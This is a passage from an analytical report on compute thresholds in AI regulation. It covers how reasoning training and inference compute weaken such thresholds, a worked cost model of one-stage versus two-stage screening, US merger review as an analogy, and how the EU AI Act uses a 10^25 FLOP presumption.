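A FLOP spent on reasoning training can improve a model far more than a FLOP spent on pre-training. OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o and received extra reinforcement learning, which likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA-diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH level 5. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the results. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of training, because o1 also spends longer on each answer.

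Second, a simple sum of pre-training and post-training compute leaves out some of the compute developers use. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. Developers also train reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Counting rules can include some of this compute, but Epoch AI stresses that nobody knows how much each use contributes to capabilities, or how the uses interact.

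A finished product can do more than the model alone. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to files, commands and other tools, which makes it much better at programming without further training.

Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this in 2024. They expected improvements after pre-training to be incremental and unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling, and they noted that some of these methods work better on larger models. They also suggested setting the compute threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. Reasoning training arrived soon afterwards and, as the next example shows, may have used up that entire margin at once.

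Transformer responds by proposing to count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model, and to cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, as some versions of California's SB 1047 did. It admits that the similarity clause is a fudge. Someone would have to test models for similarity, which brings back the screening cost that the compute threshold was meant to avoid.

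Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful because regulators can audit compute and compare it across companies. It also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute.

### Extra compute at the time of use

A user can also improve a model's answers without changing its training compute, by using more compute when running it. For example, the model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose the best.

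Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. These figures would put the same capability on either side of both the EU and US thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites one set of results that kept improving as inference compute grew by a factor of 10,000. It also notes that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it without substantial further research.

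A law could count this compute as well, but then coverage would depend on the user. The same model might not be covered when it answers a quick question, but might be covered when a company runs it for a week on one problem. The developer couldn't know the total before release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26 might help, but still describes the problem as a big challenge for compute thresholds. Ansari concludes that training compute remains useful as a pre-screen and that governments need separate rules for how people run models.

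### The case of GPT-5

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that training compute grew by roughly a factor of 100 with each earlier GPT generation, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

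Epoch AI explains this with round numbers. OpenAI might have spent about $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time and experiments than the competition allowed.

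GPT-4.5 used roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP if GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25, as estimated in the next subsection. Dividing by nine gives about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that performs equally well. A threshold of 10^26 would cover GPT-4.5 but miss the equally capable model, while a threshold of 10^25 would cover both. Epoch AI gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5, so this estimate alone is not enough to tell whether GPT-5 is above or below 10^26.

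The gap between compute and performance may be partly temporary. Reasoning training used little compute because developers had only just begun to scale it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. Further scaling would then noticeably increase total training compute, which is why Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

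### Counting the errors

To estimate how often a compute threshold misclassifies models, an analyst needs a list of models with their training compute and some measure of capability. The analyst sets a threshold for each and counts the models in the four resulting groups. Few developers publish compute figures, so the real data allow only a small demonstration.

Seven models from 2023 to 2025 have usable figures. Here, a model meets the capability threshold if it was among the best available in the first half of 2025, a judgement taken mostly from Epoch AI. This threshold is close to the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

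| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Among the best in early 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Less than 6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 2 × 10^26 | No |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (announced) | More than 6 × 10^25 | No |
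| o3 | April 2025 | Less than 6 × 10^25 | Yes |

Most of the compute figures are estimates. The GPT-4 estimate assumes that the reported 25,000 A100 chips ran for 90 days at 35% of their peak speed. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. For DeepSeek-R1, the parameter method gives 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and post-training brings the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI says only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 used less than three times GPT-4's compute and that Behemoth used more.

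With a line at three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6 × 10^25, the count is as follows.

| | Among the best | Not among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 0 | 2 (GPT-4.5, Behemoth) |
| Below the line | 2 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3) | 3 (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1) |

The threshold wrongly covers both of the models it covers, and it misses the two best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. At 10^25, the result depends on how much training compute those two used, which their developers haven't published. They probably used more than 10^25, in which case the threshold covers six models, including both of them, and precision is 2 out of 6, or 33%. If they used less, the threshold misses both and precision is zero.

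The results also depend on how capability is judged. GPT-4.5 is not counted as one of the best models, largely because of its coding ability. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. If GPT-4.5 is counted as one of the best, precision at the 6 × 10^25 threshold rises from zero to 50%, and the threshold misses two of the three leading models.

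DeepSeek-R1 is correctly left out because the capability line is set at the very top. If the law instead used a fixed level of ability, leaving R1 out could be a mistake. Epoch AI reports that R1-Zero, a close relative of R1, scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. This extra training used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If the law covered every model that scored above 60%, a compute line at 10^25 would miss R1-Zero.

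These seven models can't provide an error rate. Epoch AI singled out several of them because they broke the usual pattern, and they describe a market that stronger models have since transformed. A regulator with access to developers' confidential figures could do the count properly:

1. List every general-purpose model released in a given year with at least a tenth of the compute line, including the weak ones.
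2. Record a range for each compute figure instead of a single estimate.
3. Set the capability line before looking at the compute, so that the result doesn't influence the choice.
4. Count the boxes twice, with the uncertain figures at the low and high ends of their ranges.

The lower limit in step 1 keeps tiny models from inflating the accuracy rate. With the line at 6 × 10^25, compute classifies three of the seven models correctly, or 43%. Adding 1,000 tiny models that are plainly below both lines would raise that to 1,003 out of 1,007, or 99.6%, even though the line would still miss the two best models.

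### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

A compute threshold that works well when a legislature adopts it will miss more models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes log 10 ÷ log r years to fall tenfold. The table gives this time for three assumed rates, and its last column shows how far the threshold would have to fall in two years to keep covering a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP.

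| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 10^24 | Line needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.9 × 10^22 |

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. At the slowest of these rates, a developer could match the abilities of a 10^25 FLOP model from that month with about a ninth of the compute by August 2026. At the fastest, it would need less than 1%.

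The evidence doesn't settle which rate is right. Erben and colleagues thought in 2025 that training compute, which was growing four- to fivefold a year, was still outpacing improvements in algorithms. That would fit a threefold rate and rule out sixfold and 16-fold rates. But they call the measurement highly uncertain, because experiments on the largest models are prohibitively expensive and, in their view, breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly.

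Benchmarks can also measure progress, but developers keep replacing them as they saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts different benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that have no benchmarks in common. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Individual cases point to faster change. Ball's comparison of Cohere's model with GPT-4 implies an 18-fold fall in a year, though in parameters rather than compute. Epoch AI's account of reasoning training implies a roughly tenfold fall in pre-training compute from one set of techniques. If a gain of that size came in a year when other improvements cut compute threefold, the total fall would be about 30-fold. The gain from introducing reasoning training happens only once, so this isn't a yearly rate, but one such year is enough to make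 a legal threshold obsolete.

Strong models also reach ordinary hardware quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any capability of the most advanced models will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, partly through open models that run on a personal computer. The prediction doesn't cover how much compute those models took to train, but a regulator that reviews its compute threshold once a year could still act too late.

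### Moving the line down or up

Lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve would keep the same level of capability covered, but the workload would soon become unmanageable. Even if the threshold stays fixed, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed 10^26. The yearly increase also keeps growing. Each reduction in the threshold would add more models, including old ones that people have used for years without incident. Erben and colleagues note that the law might then need a cut-off date to exclude the older models.

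Lower compute thresholds also cover developers with less money. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, and that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the same capability would cost about $4 million after two years. Universities and small companies could then afford to train such a model, and they would have to meet obligations that lawmakers designed for the largest companies.

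Raising the threshold keeps the number of reviews manageable but exempts models whose capabilities would have justified a review a year or two earlier. Ball thinks neither raising the threshold nor keeping it at 10^26 works. If it rises, smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities without oversight, and if it stays, much of the industry eventually becomes subject to it. He would stop using compute to trigger regulation of models, though he accepts that reporting requirements could remain for the largest training runs.

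Heim and Koessler are less pessimistic, because a given capability may become less dangerous over time as defenders use AI too and society adapts. They therefore think better algorithms set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold has to fall. If evaluations keep finding that covered models are harmless, the threshold should rise. They acknowledge that the opposite is also possible, since a model might turn out to help attackers more than defenders.

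The regulator could also tie the threshold to other models, so that it moves automatically. Hooker proposes setting it each year at a percentile of the models released, alongside an index of several risk measures. The number of models covered would then depend on how many small models people publish. The top 1% is 20 models if there are 2,000 releases and 100 if there are 10,000. The regulator could instead set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues point out that developers could then influence the threshold through what they disclose, and that companies would find it harder to plan.

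In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised the EU to stop trying to follow a fixed level of capability and to use compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 immediately and reviewing it twice a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so each review would have to allow for at least a doubling. A single increase wouldn't be enough for long, because under the 2028 projection 10^26 would cover about four times their maximum of 20 models.

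If a compute threshold rises with the largest training runs, the gap between it and the compute needed for a given capability grows very quickly. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, right at the threshold, has a dangerous ability. If the threshold rises four- to fivefold a year, it reaches 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP after two years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, another developer can by then reproduce the ability with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 150 to 225 times below the threshold.

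Whether that matters depends on what the law is for. If it is meant to give the government early warning of new dangers, a threshold that follows the 10 to 20 leading models works well, and the second model with a given ability adds little new information. If it is meant to make every developer of a model with that ability guard it against theft and misuse, the threshold fails within a couple of years. Erben and colleagues accept that abilities will spread to models below the threshold. They would regulate those models mainly with other tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

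## Comparing the total cost of one test and two

A compute threshold misclassifies some models, and its errors grow as algorithms improve. Reviewing every model in depth produces fewer errors but costs far more. Heim and Koessler propose first using compute to select models for closer review, then using evaluations to decide which safeguards those models need.

### Why the crude test goes first

Their argument starts from a trade-off. Compute is easy to measure, so developers can tell whether the law applies to them, but capability evaluations track danger more closely, so the duties are more likely to fall on dangerous models. Estimating risk directly would be best in principle, but Heim and Koessler consider the methods highly immature, because a new general-purpose technology has little history to estimate from.

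The first test applies to every model, so it has to be cheap, and it has to produce a result before the earliest duties begin. A capability evaluation is too expensive, and its result comes too late. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that under a capability trigger, a developer would have to plan a training run without knowing whether the law will apply to the resulting model.

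The argument also relies on the rule of thumb that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. A regulator can require a developer to notify it and evaluate the model based on compute alone, but should impose expensive or lasting duties only after seeing the evaluation results. Heim and Koessler make an exception for a compute threshold so high that only a few rich companies cross it. Compute alone can then justify heavier duties, because few developers could face them by mistake and those few could afford them.

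Variations on this proposal have wide support. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, call compute an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that California's expert group thought compute thresholds might be the "most attractive option" for lawmakers. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, is more cautious. He thinks combining compute and evaluation results might work better than using either alone, but finds no scientific consensus on thresholds and no settled principle for weighing a test's accuracy against its cost.

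### Three costs in one sum

A simple way to do that weighing is to put a price on each kind of error and add it to the price of the tests:

Total cost = testing + (wrongly covered models × burden per model) + (missed models × harm per model)

Testing is the screening cost, including any delay, and the burden is the compliance and enforcement cost of covering a harmless model. The harm per missed model is the hardest number to supply. It counts only the expected harm that the duties would have prevented, since a law that requires just notification prevents little harm even when it covers the right model.

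Suppose a missed model has a 1 in 20 chance of enabling an incident that costs $1 billion, and that the duties would have halved this chance. Missing a model then adds $1 billion × 0.05 × 0.5, or $25 million, in expected harm.

### An illustrative example

All the figures in this example are invented. A regulator has to screen 200 models, of which 20 are dangerous. A compute check costs $10,000 per model. It flags 18 of the dangerous models and 32 of the others, which leaves 150 models unflagged, two of them dangerous. A capability review costs $500,000 per model, which is near the top of the range for real reviews. It correctly flags 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

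| Scheme | Testing cost | Missed models | Wrongly covered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | $2m | 2 | 32 |
| Review of every model | $100m | 1 | 9 |
| Two stages | $27m | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The two-stage scheme spends $2 million on compute checks and $25 million on reviews of the 50 flagged models. It misses the two dangerous models below the line, and the reviews fail to recognise 5% of the 18 above it, or 0.9 on average. (The fractions are averages over many such years.)

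Two-stage screening therefore misses more dangerous models than either single test. A model escapes coverage if either test fails to flag it, so adding a review to a compute threshold can never catch a model that the threshold missed. The review releases harmless models, cutting the number wrongly covered from 32 to 1.6.

The review costs $25 million and releases 30.4 harmless models, which works out to about $820,000 each. If the duties cost less than that per model, the regulator should rely on compute alone, however much harm a missed model does. If each missed model does $20 million of harm, the 0.9 extra misses add $18 million, and the review pays for itself only if the duties cost at least $1.4 million per model. These figures support Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light duties to a crude test, and they give a rough idea of how much light duties can cost.

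### The break-even harm

Compared with reviewing every model, the two-stage scheme saves $73 million and misses 1.9 more dangerous models, a saving of about $38 million per additional miss. It is therefore cheaper overall only if a missed model does less than $38 million of harm. In the billion-dollar incident example above, that harm is $25 million, so the two-stage scheme is cheaper, but reviewing every model would be cheaper if the chance of that incident were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 20.

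The $38 million break-even leaves out the burden on harmless models that are wrongly covered. Using two stages wrongly covers 7.4 fewer models, so at a burden of $1 million each, the break-even rises to $42 million. Delay also raises it. If each review holds up a release for a month and that costs the developer $250,000, reviewing all 200 models adds $50 million and reviewing 50 adds $12.5 million. With the cost of delay included but not the burden on harmless models, the break-even is $58 million.

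A break-even value is useful because nobody can say precisely how much harm a missed model does, but it is easier to judge whether the harm is above or below a given amount. It works less well for catastrophes. If the duties might prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion, reviewing every model is worthwhile as long as covering a dangerous model cuts the chance of that disaster by at least about 1 in 260,000, but nobody knows whether the true reduction is ten times larger or smaller than that.

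The break-even is so high because dangerous models are rare below the line. Above it, 36% of models are dangerous, and review fees come to about $1.5 million for each dangerous model recognised. Below it, 1.3% are dangerous, and the fees come to about $39 million for each one recognised. A sensible regulator would look for a cheaper way to search the 150 models below the line before deciding whether to review or ignore them.

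### A benchmark test below the line

Suppose the regulator runs a $20,000 basket of benchmarks on each of those 150 models, then reviews the ones that score highly. The basket catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Testing costs $3 million and flags 9.2 models on average, and reviewing them costs another $4.6 million. The whole scheme then costs $34.6 million, misses 1.2 dangerous models and wrongly covers two others.

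The extra $7.6 million prevents 1.7 misses, at about $4.4 million each. Reviewing every model would cost another $65 million and prevent only 0.2 more misses, at about $340 million each. The benchmarks capture most of the benefit of universal review, which would be worth its extra cost only if a missed model did hundreds of millions of dollars of harm.

The next table gives the total cost of each scheme, in millions of dollars, for three kinds of law. The first requires a notification that costs $100,000 and prevents $2 million of harm per dangerous model. The second imposes testing and security duties that cost $3 million and prevent $20 million of harm. The third also costs $3 million but prevents $500 million of harm.

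| Scheme | Notification only | Testing and security | Very large harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 9 | 138 | 1,098 |
| Review of every model | 103 | 147 | 627 |
| Two stages | 33 | 90 | 1,482 |
| Two stages with benchmarks below the line | 37 | 64 | 636 |

Each scheme's rank depends heavily on the law. The plain two-stage scheme ranks second both for notification and for testing and security. It is the worst of the four when the harm is very large, because either stage can miss a dangerous model and the scheme has no way to catch it afterward.

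On these numbers, benchmarks would be the better first test. The assumed basket catches the same 90% of dangerous models as the compute line and wrongly flags far fewer harmless ones. If the regulator dropped the compute check and ran the basket on all 200 models, it would review 27 of them and pay $17.5 million in total, with the same 2.9 misses as the two-stage scheme that starts with compute.

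This may not hold in practice, because the formula leaves out that benchmark scores arrive only after training and that developers can game them more easily than they can cut compute. The 90% figure is also generous for a test of general ability that someone would have to keep up to date. But for a law whose duties all begin at release, the case for starting with compute is weaker than Heim and Koessler (2024) suggest, because benchmarks have become cheaper and the compute threshold less accurate.

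### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest. The last column gives the harm per missed model at which the plain two-stage scheme costs the same as reviewing every model.

| Change | Review of every model | Two stages | Two stages with benchmarks | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m, 1 missed | $27m, 2.9 missed | $34.6m, 1.2 missed | $38m |
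| A review costs $100,000 | $20m, 1 missed | $7m, 2.9 missed | $10.9m, 1.2 missed | $6.8m |
| A review costs $2 million | $400m, 1 missed | $102m, 2.9 missed | $123m, 1.2 missed | $157m |
| Compute flags 12 dangerous models instead of 18 | $100m, 1 missed | $24m, 8.6 missed | $34.4m, 1.8 missed | $10m |
| A review recognises 70% of dangerous models | $100m, 6 missed | $27m, 7.4 missed | $34.6m, 6.1 missed | $52m |
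| Only 2 of the 200 models are dangerous | $100m, 0.1 missed | $20.5m, 0.3 missed | $27.9m, 0.1 missed | $418m |

The fourth row matters most for a compute trigger. Nobody has measured what share of dangerous models a legal compute line catches, and the small sample from 2023 to 2025 gives little reason to expect 90%. If the line catches only 60%, the plain two-stage scheme misses 8.6 models. Adding benchmarks below the line cuts that to 1.8, compared with 1.2 if the line catches 90%. The benchmarks are worth adding mainly because the regulator can't tell how many dangerous models its line misses.

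The fifth row shows the effect of poor elicitation. If reviews recognise only 70% of dangerous models, every scheme that relies on them misses at least six, while the plain compute line still misses two. An unreliable review does more damage when it is used to exempt models than when it is used to cover them. A regulator could therefore require stronger evidence to exempt a flagged model than to cover one, though this would wrongly cover a few more models.

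If only two of 200 models were dangerous, reviewing every model would cover 1.9 dangerous models and 9.9 harmless ones, so about five in six covered models would be harmless. If a compute check first selected which models to review, about half of the covered models would be harmless. The case for using two tests instead of one is therefore stronger when dangerous models are rare, even though each test's accuracy stays the same.

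### A cap on reviews

The shortage of people who can run a good review may limit the regulator more than money does. Suppose it can complete only 30 reviews a year and picks from the 200 models at random. It will find about three of the 20 dangerous ones.

If it picks them from the 50 models above the compute line, the result depends on how the law treats the 20 still waiting for review. If the law covers them only after a review, the scheme misses 9.7 dangerous models. If the law presumes they are covered until a review releases them, the scheme misses 2.5 but wrongly covers about 14. This choice changes the number of missed models by about seven, far more than any plausible improvement in the tests would.

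The presumption also shifts the incentive for a quick review to the developer, which will press for the review and cooperate with the testers because the law covers it by default.

With 50 models a year above the line and capacity for 30 reviews, the backlog reaches 40 models after two years, which is 16 months' work. Reviewers can use benchmark scores to decide which models to review first. At the rates assumed above, the basket would flag about 18 of the 50 models, 16 of them dangerous. Reviewing the flagged models first would take about 18 of the year's 30 reviews and cover most of the dangerous models.

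### When both tests fail on the same models

The example assumes that the two tests fail independently, so the benchmarks catch 90% of the dangerous models that the compute line misses. Each test misses 10% of dangerous models, so 1% get past both, or 0.2 out of 20. If both tests instead miss the same models, 10% get past, or two out of 20, and the benchmarks catch none that the compute line misses.

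The two tests will probably miss some of the same models. A model trained efficiently on good data may fall below the compute line and still do well on general benchmarks, so the basket would catch it. But a small model built only for hacking might fall below the line and also score poorly on science and mathematics. A dishonest developer could also make both tests fail by understating the compute and training the model to do badly on the benchmarks.

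If the basket catches only 30% of the dangerous models below the line, the extra testing costs $7 million and prevents 0.57 of a miss, which raises the cost per miss prevented from $4.4 million to about $12 million. If the basket catches none, the regulator spends $6.7 million and prevents no misses. A second test should therefore measure something the first does not. Since a general basket largely measures effective compute, a few short tests of hacking or biology might add more than several additional general benchmarks.

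Overlapping errors do not reduce coverage where both tests must flag a model before the law covers it. Below the line, the basket must flag a model and the review must then confirm it. If the tests' errors are independent, the law covers 85.5% of dangerous models there (0.9 × 0.95). If the review misses only models that the basket has already missed, the law covers 90%.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes using capability evaluations either to decide which models above the compute threshold a law covers, or to bring in models below it. The benchmark scheme does both. A law that does only the first covers fewer models than one with a compute threshold alone, and a law that does only the second covers more.

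### Random and targeted checks

A regulator could also review a random sample of models below the compute threshold in depth. Random checks appeal to lawmakers because they seem to test the threshold itself. Reviewing 15 of the 150 models would cost $7.5 million, and the regulator might find nothing.

This result lets the regulator be 95% confident only that fewer than about 18% of the models are dangerous, because at that rate 15 picks would all be harmless about 5% of the time (0.82^15). (In a pool of only 150 models, the exact limit is slightly lower, at 25 models, or 17%.) In the example, two models are actually dangerous. Lowering the limit to about 5% would take 46 reviews that all found harmless models, at a cost of $23 million, nearly as much as reviewing all 50 models above the line.

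Fifteen random reviews would have about an 82% chance of missing both dangerous models. For nearly the same money, the benchmarks and the reviews that follow them find 1.7 of the two on average, compared with 0.19 for the random reviews.

A positive result is also hard to interpret. The review wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, so 15 random checks produce 0.74 false alarms on average, four times the number of real discoveries. The chance of flagging at least one harmless model is better than even. The regulator would have to repeat the review before concluding that its threshold had failed.

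Random selection is the only method that can reveal a kind of danger that all the other tests miss. Benchmarks only find models that do well on benchmarks, and tips from competitors or customers only find models that somebody has noticed. A handful of random checks a year also means that no developer below the line can be sure of escaping a review. But a few clean results are not enough evidence for a regulator to claim that its line works.

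### What the forecast adds

The example's 50 models above the line are invented, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Reviewing them all at $500,000 each would cost about $83 million, with a range of $52 million to $153 million across that interval.

That total builds up over several years. About 30 models had passed the threshold by April 2025, so the forecast implies an average of roughly 37 more a year, with the yearly number above that by 2028. A regulator capped at 30 reviews a year would fall behind.

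The forecast doesn't estimate how many of the 165 models will be dangerous, so the count enters only the first term of the formula. It also only approximates the number of covered models. It includes models that companies release only in China, which the EU's law wouldn't cover, and image and video generators, which the law might not cover. It leaves out companies that modify somebody else's model and may take on duties as a result.

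Raising the threshold to 10^26, which 81 models are forecast to pass, would avoid 84 reviews and save $42 million. For each dangerous model it would have recognised, the regulator saves $44 million if one of those 84 models is dangerous, or $4.4 million if ten are.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would keep the workload steadier. The forecast puts about 14 to 16 new models a year above that threshold, with a range of 6 to 35. Reviewing them would cost $7 million to $8 million in a typical year and $17.5 million at the top of the range.

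### Merger control as a working example

Heim and Koessler point to other laws that first apply a simple numerical threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. American merger control is a particularly useful comparison because the government publishes figures for each step every year.

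The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report most acquisitions above a certain value, which rose to $126.4 million in February 2025, and usually to wait 30 days before completing them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) both read the filings. If a deal looks worrying, one of them investigates, and it may issue a "second request" for more documents and data. The companies then can't complete the deal until they have complied and, in most cases, waited another 30 days.

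FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* gives these figures for the year to September 2025:

| Step | Deals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, and eligible for a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| Initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action against a reported deal | 16 | 0.8% |

(The 16 actions are those that became public during the year, so some of them may concern deals from the year before.)

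Most companies file a form, wait a month and hear nothing more. Only about one deal in 50 reaches the expensive step, whereas a quarter of the models in the example above get a full review. The difference comes from the step in between, where officials read the filings on all 1,944 deals and drop nine-tenths of them. A benchmark basket could screen models above a compute threshold in the same way.

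Deal size is a crude proxy for harm to competition, much as compute is for danger. Of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, 21% received a second request, which the agencies send when they want to examine a deal more closely, compared with 1.4% of those between $150 million and $200 million. But there are so many more small deals that 21 of the 41 second requests went to deals worth less than $1 billion. Raising the reporting threshold to $1 billion would have removed about two-thirds of the reported deals, including those 21.

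The agencies can do this calculation only because they see the smaller deals. An AI regulator that gets no information from developers below its compute threshold has no such table and can't tell what it would miss by raising the threshold. This is an argument for two compute thresholds, a low one that triggers a short notification and a higher one that triggers the review.

The figures also suggest how a review cap works in practice. Eligible deals more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, from 1,580 to 3,413, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. In 2022, there were 3,029 eligible deals and 47 second requests. The additional deals may have been less worrying, or the agencies may not have had the staff to investigate more of them. The FTC and DOJ don't say which, but in ten years the annual number of second requests has never exceeded 66.

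Companies have to report only mergers above the threshold, but antitrust law applies to every merger. Two of the year's 18 enforcement actions concerned deals that the companies had not reported under the Act. That share doesn't measure how many harmful mergers fall below the threshold, because nobody examines most of those deals. The agencies have the same problem as the regulator with its 15 random checks, and they deal with it by following up leads. They look for unreported deals in the news and trade press, and hear about others from competitors, customers and suppliers.

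Congress required companies to give notice before merging because courts often refused to undo mergers afterwards, so the harm to consumers continued indefinitely. The case for acting early is stronger for AI models in one respect, since a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. But the second stage is easier for merger officials, who can demand documents about a deal the companies have already described, while an evaluator has to find abilities that even the developer may not know about.

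Even a cheap first test can lead to a dispute about its cost. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer filing form because they considered the nearly 50-year-old one inadequate for modern mergers and wanted to spot problem deals within the first 30 days. A federal court struck down the new form a year later, and the agencies went back to accepting the old one while they appealed. In March 2026 they asked the public how to improve the new form, saying they wanted to reduce the burden on deals that pose no problem.

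## How the European Union combines a compute line with capability criteria

The EU's AI Act bases its legal test on what a model can do, but uses a compute line to determine who bears the burden of proof. A provider, meaning a developer that places a model on the EU market, takes on the extra duties once the model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, unless it persuades the European Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. Below that line, the duties apply only if the Commission shows that the model is among the most advanced.

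### A capability test with a compute shortcut

The Act's extra duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51(1), a model falls in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) sets the standard by comparison, so a model's capabilities count as high-impact if they "match or exceed" what the leading models have shown. Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security or rights on a large scale.

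The first way is a pure capability trigger, which would take a lot of work to apply because somebody would have to compare every new model with the most advanced ones. Article 51(2) avoids this by presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as only one of the relevant approximations for capabilities and calls the line an initial threshold, to which the Commission should later add benchmarks.

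The model must also be general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also contain the rules for counting compute, use a lower line of 10^23 FLOP to identify general-purpose models among those that generate language, or images or video from text. A model's capabilities can override this lower line in either direction. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can do little else, while a model below 10^23 is general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. An exemption from the 10^25 line is harder to get, because it requires a decision from the Commission.

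### Notice before there is a model to test

Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model passes the line or when the provider knows that it will. Suppose the developer in the earlier worked example has reserved 10,000 chips for 90 days, enough for about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If it commits the chips a week before training starts, its notice is due a week into the run, although the run doesn't pass 10^25 FLOP until about day 33.

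The notice adds little to the compute paperwork. But the provider has to submit any argument against classification with the notice, when its model is at most partly trained.

### What a rebuttal has to show

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk even though it passes the compute threshold. The European Commission accepts that a provider can in principle rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities by showing that its model does not or will not have them. It considers this appropriate where the provider thinks the model's compute gives a misleading picture of its capabilities.

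The provider has to supply the evidence. The Commission expects whatever the provider knows about the model's capabilities at the time, including benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts based on smaller versions. It also strongly advises providers to include other details that bear on capability:

- the model's design, number of parameters and number of training examples
- how the provider selected and processed the data, and which training techniques it used
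- the kinds of input and output the model handles, the tools it will use and the length of text it can take in

The provider's arguments must meet the demanding standard of "manifestly calling into question this presumption". The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the line. A provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore better placed to rebut the presumption than one whose model used 2 × 10^26, even if both submit the same benchmark scores.

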